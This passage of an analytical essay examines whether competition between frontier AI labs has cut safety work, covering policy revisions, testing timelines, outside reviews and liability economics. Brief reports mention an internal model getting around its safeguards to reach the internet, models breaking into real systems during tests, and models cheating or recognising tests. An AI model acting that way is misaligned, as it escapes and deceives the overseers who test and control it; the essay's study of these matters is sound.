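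Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer could no longer do useful safety research. This is close to Polborn's result that a single eager rival can determine how careful everyone is. Anthropic added that the situation it described had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

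Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had. The change weakened its promises about future models.

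An appendix sets out how Anthropic would respond to its competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace top research teams or greatly speed up their work.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
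| Every rival with such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed the rivals' safeguards, and delay as needed until it does |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | None |

Anthropic promises to hold back a dangerous model if it has a clear lead, but not if a careless rival is close behind. If the company means what it wrote, competition accounts for the difference. This is a statement of intent, however, like the scientists' answers in Hill and Stein's survey. Anthropic may also never have to keep its promise, because the leading labs are so close together that it will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

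Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change in a post about version 3.0. Its capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. The company also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate, and said that it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A monopolist couldn't provide that security either, although it could wait for better technology without being overtaken. Anthropic had been able to introduce the safeguards it had needed so far at a reasonable cost, so by its own account competition had not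 yet made it give any of them up.

The old promise was also weaker than many readers thought. Williams and Freund describe an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the clause to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

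Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, and Williams and Freund worry that they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

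Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover, which still leaves the decision with the company. An April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The July revision narrowed internal access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on its policy page, updated on 2 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a policy on the speed of its research.

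### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

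The clause allows a race to the bottom to begin but tries to limit how far it goes. If OpenAI keeps its word, it could lower its standards only part of the way towards a careless rival's. Suppose a safeguard blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests at OpenAI and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 40 per cent. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 70 and argue that anyone who wants dangerous help will use the rival's model anyway. A third lab with the same kind of clause could then point to both companies and settle at 60. Each step would add little to the risk by itself, and OpenAI and the third lab would both still be more careful than the rival.

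OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment, but companies don't announce most decisions about testing. The clause should therefore be easier to monitor than an informal decision to test less.

### How long outsiders have to test a model

Four days before OpenAI published that clause, Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test models, down from months. The article, which drew on eight people familiar with the testing, attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

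Testers complained again in July 2026. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had only days for testing where they used to have weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, and they reached its usage cap before they had asked all their questions. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, said that testers depend on the companies' goodwill for access and must "stay on their good side". That gives them a reason to play down their complaints in public, so the complaints they do make may deserve more weight.

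Companies sometimes disclose how long outsiders had to test a model before its release. The blogger miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, drawing on system cards (the reports companies publish with their models) and testers' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some entries by hand. The table gives most of the figures. METR is a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, SecureBio specializes in biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body.

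| Model | Release | Outside testers | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
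| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

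The figures for testing time fall sharply after 2024, but the earlier and later ones measure different things. OpenAI began recruiting experts seven months before it released GPT-4, and it did not say how long each expert had access to the model. The later figures count the days that one organisation had access to a model or spent testing it.

It is fairer to compare how long the same tester had with the same company's models. METR had 6 to 12 days with OpenAI's models in September 2024, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with a later, smaller update. The UK institute had less than a week with one Claude model, eight days with the next and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures don't show a general decline since late 2024, though the most recent figure for Anthropic is very low.

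The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but no tester in the table has disclosed that much work on a single model since GPT-4o. Short notice can also prevent a test from happening. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive people, got its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

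A company can also give outside testers a long period while rushing its own safety staff. Invited testers began work on GPT-4o in early March 2024, more than two months before its release. But Seetharaman (2024) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* that OpenAI's own safety staff had nine days to assess the model, because executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. GPT-4o came out on 13 May, the day before the conference opened. This is one of the few reports that link a specific cut in testing to a specific rival.

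### Staff, computing power and grades

The best-known broken promise about resources also comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said on resigning that the team had struggled for compute and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune that about half of the roughly thirty people at OpenAI working on the long-term risks of AGI had left.

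OpenAI's safety team lost out to other uses for scarce chips, but competition may not have been the reason. ChatGPT had become enormously popular, and OpenAI would have wanted chips to serve its users even if it had no rivals. Competition makes the shortage worse by giving the company another reason to train its next model sooner. OpenAI hasn't published who got the chips that the safety team asked for, which one would need to know to separate the effect of competition from that of customer demand.

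By 2026 there were signs that safety work was growing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most came from the teams that build its models, so the company gave up some capability work to make the change. But the share of its research staff working on safety can't be calculated without the total number of people in each area. Anthropic also estimated that safety work took 6 per cent of its research compute, but that estimate covers a single week, and a trend needs at least two figures measured in the same way.

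Outside grades for AI companies' safety practices rose during one of the most competitive years in the industry's history. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against AI risks, has a panel of experts assign the grades. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic went from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. The institute changed some of its criteria during that year, and the grades depend a good deal on published policies and reports, so some of the improvement may reflect more disclosure. In December 2025, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep AI under human control.

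More recent judgements have been harsher. Nolan writes that days before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. A company that strengthens all its safeguards can still face such protests if the danger from its models grows faster than the safeguards improve.

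### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews are a better guide to the quality of safety work than head counts, because its researchers examined the company's argument for going ahead. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low.

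In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might act against their users or makers (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

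That review was fairly light, since it relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company removed nothing. A review with much deeper access followed on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the mid-July models posed low risk, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

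If safety depends mainly on models being too weak to do much harm, it will decline as they improve, unless safeguards improve at least as fast. Competition speeds up model development and takes people and chips away from safeguards. But METR's findings don't show that competition caused the weaknesses. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on such tests only because training taught it to pass them. A lab with no rivals would have the same problem, though it would have more time to work on it.

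Competition also affects what outsiders may publish. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had mattered most to METR's conclusions. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. The cuts may be a sincere attempt to slow the race, but they would also protect a commercial lead. Either way, readers have to take more on trust than they would if Anthropic had no rivals.

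### Delays in the middle of a race

The strongest evidence that competition has not simply reduced safety work is that both leading labs have slowed their own development despite their close rivalry. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, and that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off the main training of its next model until at least January. Both companies acknowledged that they could fall behind by slowing down.

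Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said it could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Delays for safety had happened before. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, while Chinese labs were releasing strong open models every few weeks. OpenAI released the model in August.

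Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, so the delay did not seem to alarm investors. They may have expected the company to save money or to avoid an expensive accident. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them overblown. Any investor who believed the rumours had a reason to buy unrelated to the delay.

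Incidents explain much of the timing. OpenAI acted after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes made after the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company blamed poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Amodei said the November delay was a precaution and not a response to any incident, though it came after months of incidents.

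Anthropic has also finished some safety work early. It had given itself until 1 January 2027 to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic reported that it reached this goal on 6 October. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, desks and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

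These steps show that labs can do safety work despite competition, but not how much they would have done without it. Suppose a lab would spend 20 per cent of its effort on safety if it had no rivals, but in a race would spend 5 per cent before a serious incident and 10 per cent after it. Its safety work would double after the incident but still be half what it would be without rivals.

### Looking for the effect of competition

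Tests may have become shorter for several reasons besides competition. OpenAI cited automation, and a week of automated testing may well cover more than a month of testing by hand. But testers told Axios that bigger tests were becoming too expensive to run, and that models had begun to cheat and to recognise when they were being tested, so testers may now have to do more work to reach the same confidence.

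More frequent releases can also shorten each test without reducing total testing time. A lab that releases one model a year and tests it for twelve weeks tests for as long in total as a lab that releases six and tests each for two weeks. The testing periods that METR and OpenAI disclosed for 2025 add up to eight or nine weeks, compared with less than two for 2024. Testers can also reuse much of their work if a new model differs little from the last one. But competition may be the reason for the frequent releases, so a study that adjusted for them could remove part of the effect it was meant to find.

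Companies may also have changed their minds about which risks matter. OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk, and Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of these decisions may be right. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a dangerous model could do harm while the company is still training or testing it. If so, labs should do some of their testing earlier, and a shorter test before release could be part of a better plan.

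A rule that requires less frequent testing can be an improvement, even though it would look like a cut to someone who counted only how often a company tested its models. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full sets of evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy updates that its staff had finished one round three days late because they wanted to do it properly, and that the longer interval would prevent rushed work.

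Researchers could isolate the effect of competition by studying a rival's surprise release, because other labs don't choose its date. They could compare how safety work changes after the release at a lab it threatens and at one it doesn't. Suppose the threatened lab cuts its testing from 30 days to 18, while the other cuts from 30 to 25 because both have automated some tests. The release would then account for 7 of the 12 days cut at the threatened lab, assuming that both labs would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

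Nobody appears to have published this comparison for frontier labs. It would need dated records of testing, staff and compute, which the labs keep private. It would also need a lab that the surprise doesn't threaten, but the leading labs all compete for the same customers. Only a handful of frontier labs exist to compare.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025 allows a rough before-and-after comparison of safety testing at OpenAI. A week after the release, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring forward some releases. METR had 6 to 12 days with OpenAI's models in September 2024, 7 days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and at least 15 with o3 and o4-mini in April, so its testing time did not clearly fall. Criddle's sources said that some other testers had less than a week with o3, so METR's experience may not be typical. On the day R1 came out, President Trump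 also revoked an order that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, so even a sharp fall in testing could have been due to either competition or the change in policy.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a surprise changing a company's safety checks. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Within two months, The New York Times' *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023) reported that Google had created a fast track for its ethics reviews and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that the manager in charge of those reviews had overruled staff who thought Google's chatbot, Bard, wasn't ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had shared the decision. The timing and Google's own presentation both point to competition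 as the cause. But the reviews dealt mainly with problems such as false or offensive answers, which are much less serious than the disasters that frontier labs now plan for.

ChatGPT may have changed Anthropic's plans as well. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. Anthropic therefore stopped holding back after others caught up, as the appendix it wrote three years later would allow. Its reasoning was sensible, since holding back a model does less to slow a race when the public already has something similar. But if every lab reasons this way, one lab's release of a new kind of model will lead the others to release theirs.

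Companies' own explanations are the most direct evidence that competition led them to cut safety work, but they can also be excuses, since a company that cuts testing to save money would rather blame its rivals. One way to check an explanation is to see whether the company adopts precautions that require almost no time. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. A board meeting takes a few hours, so fear of falling behind is a poor reason not to require board approval.

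If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals already pose similar risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Readers could then check each appeal to competition against what rivals were doing at the time, unless Anthropic redacted the comparison.

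## Whether risk-takers are shielded from the harm they cause

A company that skips a safety test saves time immediately, but may have to pay later if its product does harm. The most that victims can collect depends on what the company owns, because limited liability protects its owners' houses and savings. Lawyers call a person or firm judgment proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it has caused. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm exactly like one that does $30,000.

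Suppose a firm must choose between two projects. The safe one earns 10. The risky one earns 30 with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it earns nothing and causes harm of 200. The firm can pay only 20. The risky project's expected value is then

$$\text{to society: } 0.8\times 30 - 0.2\times 200 = -16 \qquad \text{to the firm: } 0.8\times 30 - 0.2\times 20 = 20$$

The firm chooses the risky project, which earns it twice as much as the safe one. The two results differ by 36, which is the expected harm that victims bear without compensation.

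Shavell distinguishes this problem of too much dangerous activity from the problem of taking too little care in that activity. Suppose a precaution costs 6 and halves the chance of disaster. It reduces expected harm by 20 and raises expected earnings by 3, so it is worth 23 to society. The firm gains the 3 in earnings but saves only 2 in damages, so it skips the precaution. It would take the precaution if it could pay more than 30 in damages, and it would switch to the safe project if it could pay more than 110. A firm can therefore have enough reason to take precautions, or to choose the safe project, even if it could not pay for all the harm a disaster would cause.

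Fear of ruin can make people with limited assets unusually careful. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that some people who couldn't pay damages in full spend more on care than some who could. Damages of $1 million would take everything from a shopkeeper who owns $900,000, but only a small fraction of a billionaire's wealth.

A large company can also shield its assets from liability. Ringleb and Wiggins found in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that large firms tended to leave hazardous production to small firms with few assets to lose.

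Frontier labs are much richer than the firms in these examples, but they could do much more harm. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. On that basis, a disaster that killed a million people would do over $10 trillion of harm, about eight times what Anthropic or OpenAI is worth. Victims would collect far less than an eighth of that, because a lab's market value rests on future profits and would collapse after such a disaster. They would also share what was left with other creditors, such as the lab's suppliers of computing power.

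### Reducing the loss or reducing its probability

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished "self-insurance", which makes a loss smaller, from "self-protection", which makes it less likely. The distinction applies to bunkers as well as to companies. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of later research by Courbage, Rey and Treich, adds that many measures do both. Good brakes, for example, prevent some car crashes and make others less severe.

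A hedge against disaster can weaken the motive to prevent it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost a company's owner 100. A shortcut would earn the owner 6 but raise the chance to 20 per cent, adding 10 to the expected loss, so the owner declines. If the owner pays 2 for a shelter that cuts the personal loss to 40, the shortcut adds only 4 to the expected loss. The owner then takes it, and everyone without a shelter faces twice the risk.

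Insurance doesn't always make people less careful. In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker weigh the weaker motive to take care against the lower premiums that careful customers may pay. An insurer that saw the owner take the shortcut would raise the price of full cover from 10 to 20, and the owner would decline. Courbage and colleagues note that people may even take more care with insurance priced this way than with none.

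Nobody charges the owner of a shelter more for running a reckless business. A shelter is therefore like insurance from a company that can't see what its customers do, and Ehrlich and Becker expected people with such insurance to do less to prevent losses. This gives a sound economic basis to Rushkoff's "insulation equation", in which people work out how much they must earn to escape the damage they do by earning it. But the reasoning applies only to owners who trust their shelters and whose own conduct changes the chance of disaster.

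If the shelter in the example worked only half the time, the owner's average loss in a disaster would be 70. The shortcut would add 7 to the expected loss, so the owner would decline it again. The men Rushkoff described to Hendrix had similar doubts, since they wanted to know how to control their guards once money was worthless. Courbage and colleagues report that a more cautious person may spend less on protection that might fail, because the worst outcome is to pay for a shelter and still suffer the whole disaster.

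### What technology leaders have bought

Rushkoff's five men were anonymous, but the journalist Evan Osnos named many of the people in his 2017 New Yorker article on wealthy survivalists. He described his reporting in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. Steve Huffman, who ran the discussion site Reddit, had eye surgery partly because he thought glasses or contact lenses would handicap him if society broke down. He also kept food, guns and motorcycles. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook employee, bought five acres on an island and took generators and ammunition there.

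Osnos also spent a night in a former missile silo in Kansas that a developer had turned into underground flats. A full-floor flat cost about $3 million, and the silo had food and fuel for 75 people. The developer said he had sold every flat except his own.

Osnos's interviews give Rushkoff's argument some support that Rushkoff's own meeting didn't. People in Silicon Valley told Osnos that AI might put many people out of work and turn them against those who had built it. They feared a harm their own industry might cause, and they described their preparations as hedging. But they also feared earthquakes, epidemics and political breakdown, which a software company can do little to cause. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, disliked the trend and asked people who talked about the apocalypse how much they had given to their local homeless shelter.

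It is hard to say how common such preparations are. In a passage from Osnos's article quoted by The American Conservative, the investor Reid Hoffman guesses that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some kind of hideaway, though he adds that the ordinary wish for a holiday home is also part of the decision. Rushkoff told the Californian radio station KCRW that the super-rich put about 20 per cent of their assets into a "Plan B". For someone with $10 billion, that would be $2 billion, enough to buy more than 600 of the flats in Kansas. The figure seems far too high unless it includes ordinary property or investments such as space companies.

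Later reports have added prominent names, and *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) lists several. Mark Zuckerberg has been building an underground space of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter". The investor Peter Thiel has citizenship and land in New Zealand. Sam Altman said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks, potassium iodide and land in California that he could fly to. His supplies seem better suited to nuclear war or an epidemic than to an AI that escapes human control. Potassium iodide, for example, protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. Other coverage adds less new information than its volume suggests. For instance, RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* (2025) opens by retelling Rushkoff's story of the five men.

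Selling shares is a more ordinary hedge and probably a more important one. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Suppose a founder's whole fortune is $1 billion of shares in one company, and a shortcut has a 90 per cent chance of raising their value by a fifth and a 10 per cent chance of making them worthless. A founder who follows the Kelly rule will refuse, because the rule forbids any bet that could lose everything. If the founder first sells half the shares for cash, the same shortcut is worth as much to them as a certain gain of about $17 million.

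### Whether protected people take more risk

These cases show that some powerful people in technology own hedges, but not that they would run their companies more carefully without those hedges. Wealth alone could explain why someone owns a shelter. Courbage and colleagues describe a model by Lee (2005) in which money is worth more to people in good health. In this model, richer people spend more both on limiting harm to their health and on preventing it. A billionaire might therefore both buy a bunker and pay for more safety research than a poorer person would.

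Worry about a catastrophe can also lead a person both to plan a shelter and to work on prevention. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, which is probably the best-known link between bunkers and AI. He also spent years on prevention, first helping to lead the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superintelligent AI and later founding a company called Safe Superintelligence.

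Nobody appears to have compared how people run their companies before and after they buy a shelter, but there is better evidence on financial protection. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some lower courts had already been lenient towards parent companies, so the ruling changed more for some subsidiaries than for others. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups and found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent where parents gained protection. The rise seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher output.

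Drivers seem to respond similarly. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory, and concluded that wider insurance led to more road deaths. Insurance can't undo a driver's injuries, so financial protection can make people less careful even when they remain in physical danger.

The pollution study is the closest to Rushkoff's claim because it concerns companies and harm to bystanders. It found a modest effect. That effect came from a change in the company's own exposure, so the study supports the argument about limited liability much better than the argument about bunkers.

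### Races that need no hedge

In several of the race models, a disaster ends every firm's profits and nobody can hedge against it. The firms race anyway, because each one's restraint would let a rival win. Taking away executives' shelters would therefore not change the races in these models. Altman also seems to think shelters are no use against the worst outcomes. When a Wall Street Journal interviewer asked about his own in October 2023, he replied that none of it would help if AGI went wrong.

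Hedges matter most for harms that the company and its owners survive. A company whose model helps criminals empty other people's bank accounts may lose some customers and pay a fine. A lab-made virus might kill millions of people while those with remote estates and private doctors stay safe. In such cases, a hedge can add to the pressure to gamble that the owner already faces in a race.

Experts think AI companies are partly shielded from the harm they cause. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to 24 kinds of risk. The median rating was 4 or 5 for users and the public across nearly all risks, and typically 3 or 4 for AI developers, who face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got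 a 2. These ratings are opinions about exposure, and the experts agreed much less on the middle ratings than on the extremes.

The same experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues call this gap a form of moral hazard, though they note that it also exists in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Those industries use compulsory standards, enforcement and liability to narrow it, while comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

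### Making companies pay

Courts use two main rules for accidents. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The table applies both rules, and compulsory insurance, to the firm that can pay only 20, assuming that reasonable care means taking the precaution that costs 6.

| Expected value | Safe project | Risky project, no precaution | Risky project with precaution |
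|---|---|---|---|
| To society | 10 | −16 | 1 |
| To the firm under strict liability | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| To the firm under negligence | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| To the firm with full insurance, if the insurer can see the precaution | 10 | −16 | 1 |
| To the firm with full insurance, if the insurer can't see it and charges 40 | 10 | −16 | −19 |

Under a negligence rule, the firm takes the precaution because a careful firm owes nothing. Shavell found that this rule can lead firms to take proper care even when they couldn't pay for the whole accident. But the firm still chooses the risky project, even though the safe one would be better for society. Courts would also have to decide what counts as reasonable care for a new technology, which is difficult when rival labs disagree about which tests matter.

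Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the expected harm in advance, so it chooses the safe project. It wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because a fair premium would be 40 and its expected payment without insurance is only 4. The same is true of the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example, because seven tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

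An insured firm may stop taking care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they can't. In his earlier paper, he imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. With its own money no longer at stake, the company might cut inspections or staff training that its insurer can't easily check. An insurer covering an AI lab could confirm that the lab has hired outside testers, but would find it much harder to judge whether their tests could detect a model that behaves well only when watched.

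Insurers have been wary of covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by a fault in a widely used model. The newspaper had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed that figure.

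An insurance exclusion can make companies more careful, because they must pay for accidents themselves, up to the value of their assets. But victims bear any harm beyond that, and companies lose the premium from which they could have judged how dangerous their plans were.

Lawsuits have started to move some costs back to AI companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her teenage son's suicide. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and several similar ones. In August 2025 the parents of another teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google. If a court accepted that argument, a company could owe damages for cutting safety testing to beat a competitor to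 market.

In the largest payment of 2025, which was unrelated to safety, Anthropic agreed in September to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion, so even a record copyright settlement cost it less than 1 per cent of its value.

### Harms too large for damages

In these cases the victims could name the company they blamed, and the company still existed to pay damages. A very large disaster might meet neither condition. If terrorists used several AI models to design a virus, each lab could blame the terrorists or the other labs, and no lab could pay damages for all the deaths.

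In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests that courts should charge labs for the risk of an AI disaster before one happens. When a lab causes a small accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the lab had run. If 10,000 small accidents happen for every one that does $10 trillion of harm, an extra $1 billion for each small accident would cover the expected cost of the large one. But nobody knows the true ratio, and some disasters may come without any small accidents first. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, so a lab whose accident did $5 million of harm would usually pay less than $50 million in punitive damages.

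Governments could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do dangerous work. Shavell objects that this would needlessly exclude some firms. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of harm, but the expected harm to its neighbours might be only $100,000, which a small firm could afford. In AI, a minimum high enough to cover a catastrophe would exclude every lab, and a lower one would mainly protect the largest labs from new competitors.

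Criminal penalties can deter people who wouldn't be careful if only money were at stake, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. But like damages, they work only if a court still exists after the disaster. Safety rules that a lab must meet before it trains or releases a model don't depend on that, and they work the same way however little the lab owns. Shavell points out that these rules depend on the regulator knowing which precautions to require. A firm that follows them also pays nothing for the remaining danger, so it may still take on too many risky projects.

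## Whether AI companies would slow down if their rivals did

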